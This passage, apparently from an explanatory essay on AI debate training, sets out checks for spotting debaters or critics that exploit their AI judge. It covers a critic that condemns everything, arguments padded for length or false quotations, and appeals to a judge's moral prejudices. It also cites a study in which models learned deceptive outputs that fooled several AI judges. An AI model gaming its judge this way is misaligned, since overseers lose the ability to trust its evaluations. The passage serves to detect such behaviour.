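- Arguments get longer, more emphatic or more often addressed to the judge.
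- The judge's explanations get shorter and repeat one side's words.
- The critic never concedes anything.

Researchers could also give the trained critic two opposite answers to attack. If the judge rejects "give the drug to the patient who would gain 40 years" in 90% of debates, and also rejects "don't give it to that patient" in 90%, the critic is winning regardless of which answer it attacks. Researchers can run this test without deciding who should get the drug. It would have caught a critic like the one Wells and colleagues trained, which condemned everything.

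Irving and colleagues suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or with independent tests. Developers could send a sample of debates to people with more time and expertise. If these people disagreed with the usual judge more often as training continued, the debaters would probably be exploiting that judge. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they weren't, because the same arguments could fool both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one AI judge learned to produce deceptive outputs that also scored well with other strong AI judges on a common benchmark.

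Finally, developers could mix factual questions with known answers into training. Wells and colleagues mention this possibility for tasks that mostly lack known answers. If the judge's accuracy on those questions fell, developers would know something had gone wrong. This check would catch tricks that work on any subject, such as length or false quotations. It would miss a debater that argues honestly about physics but has learned to appeal to the judge's moral prejudices in short, calm and consistent arguments.
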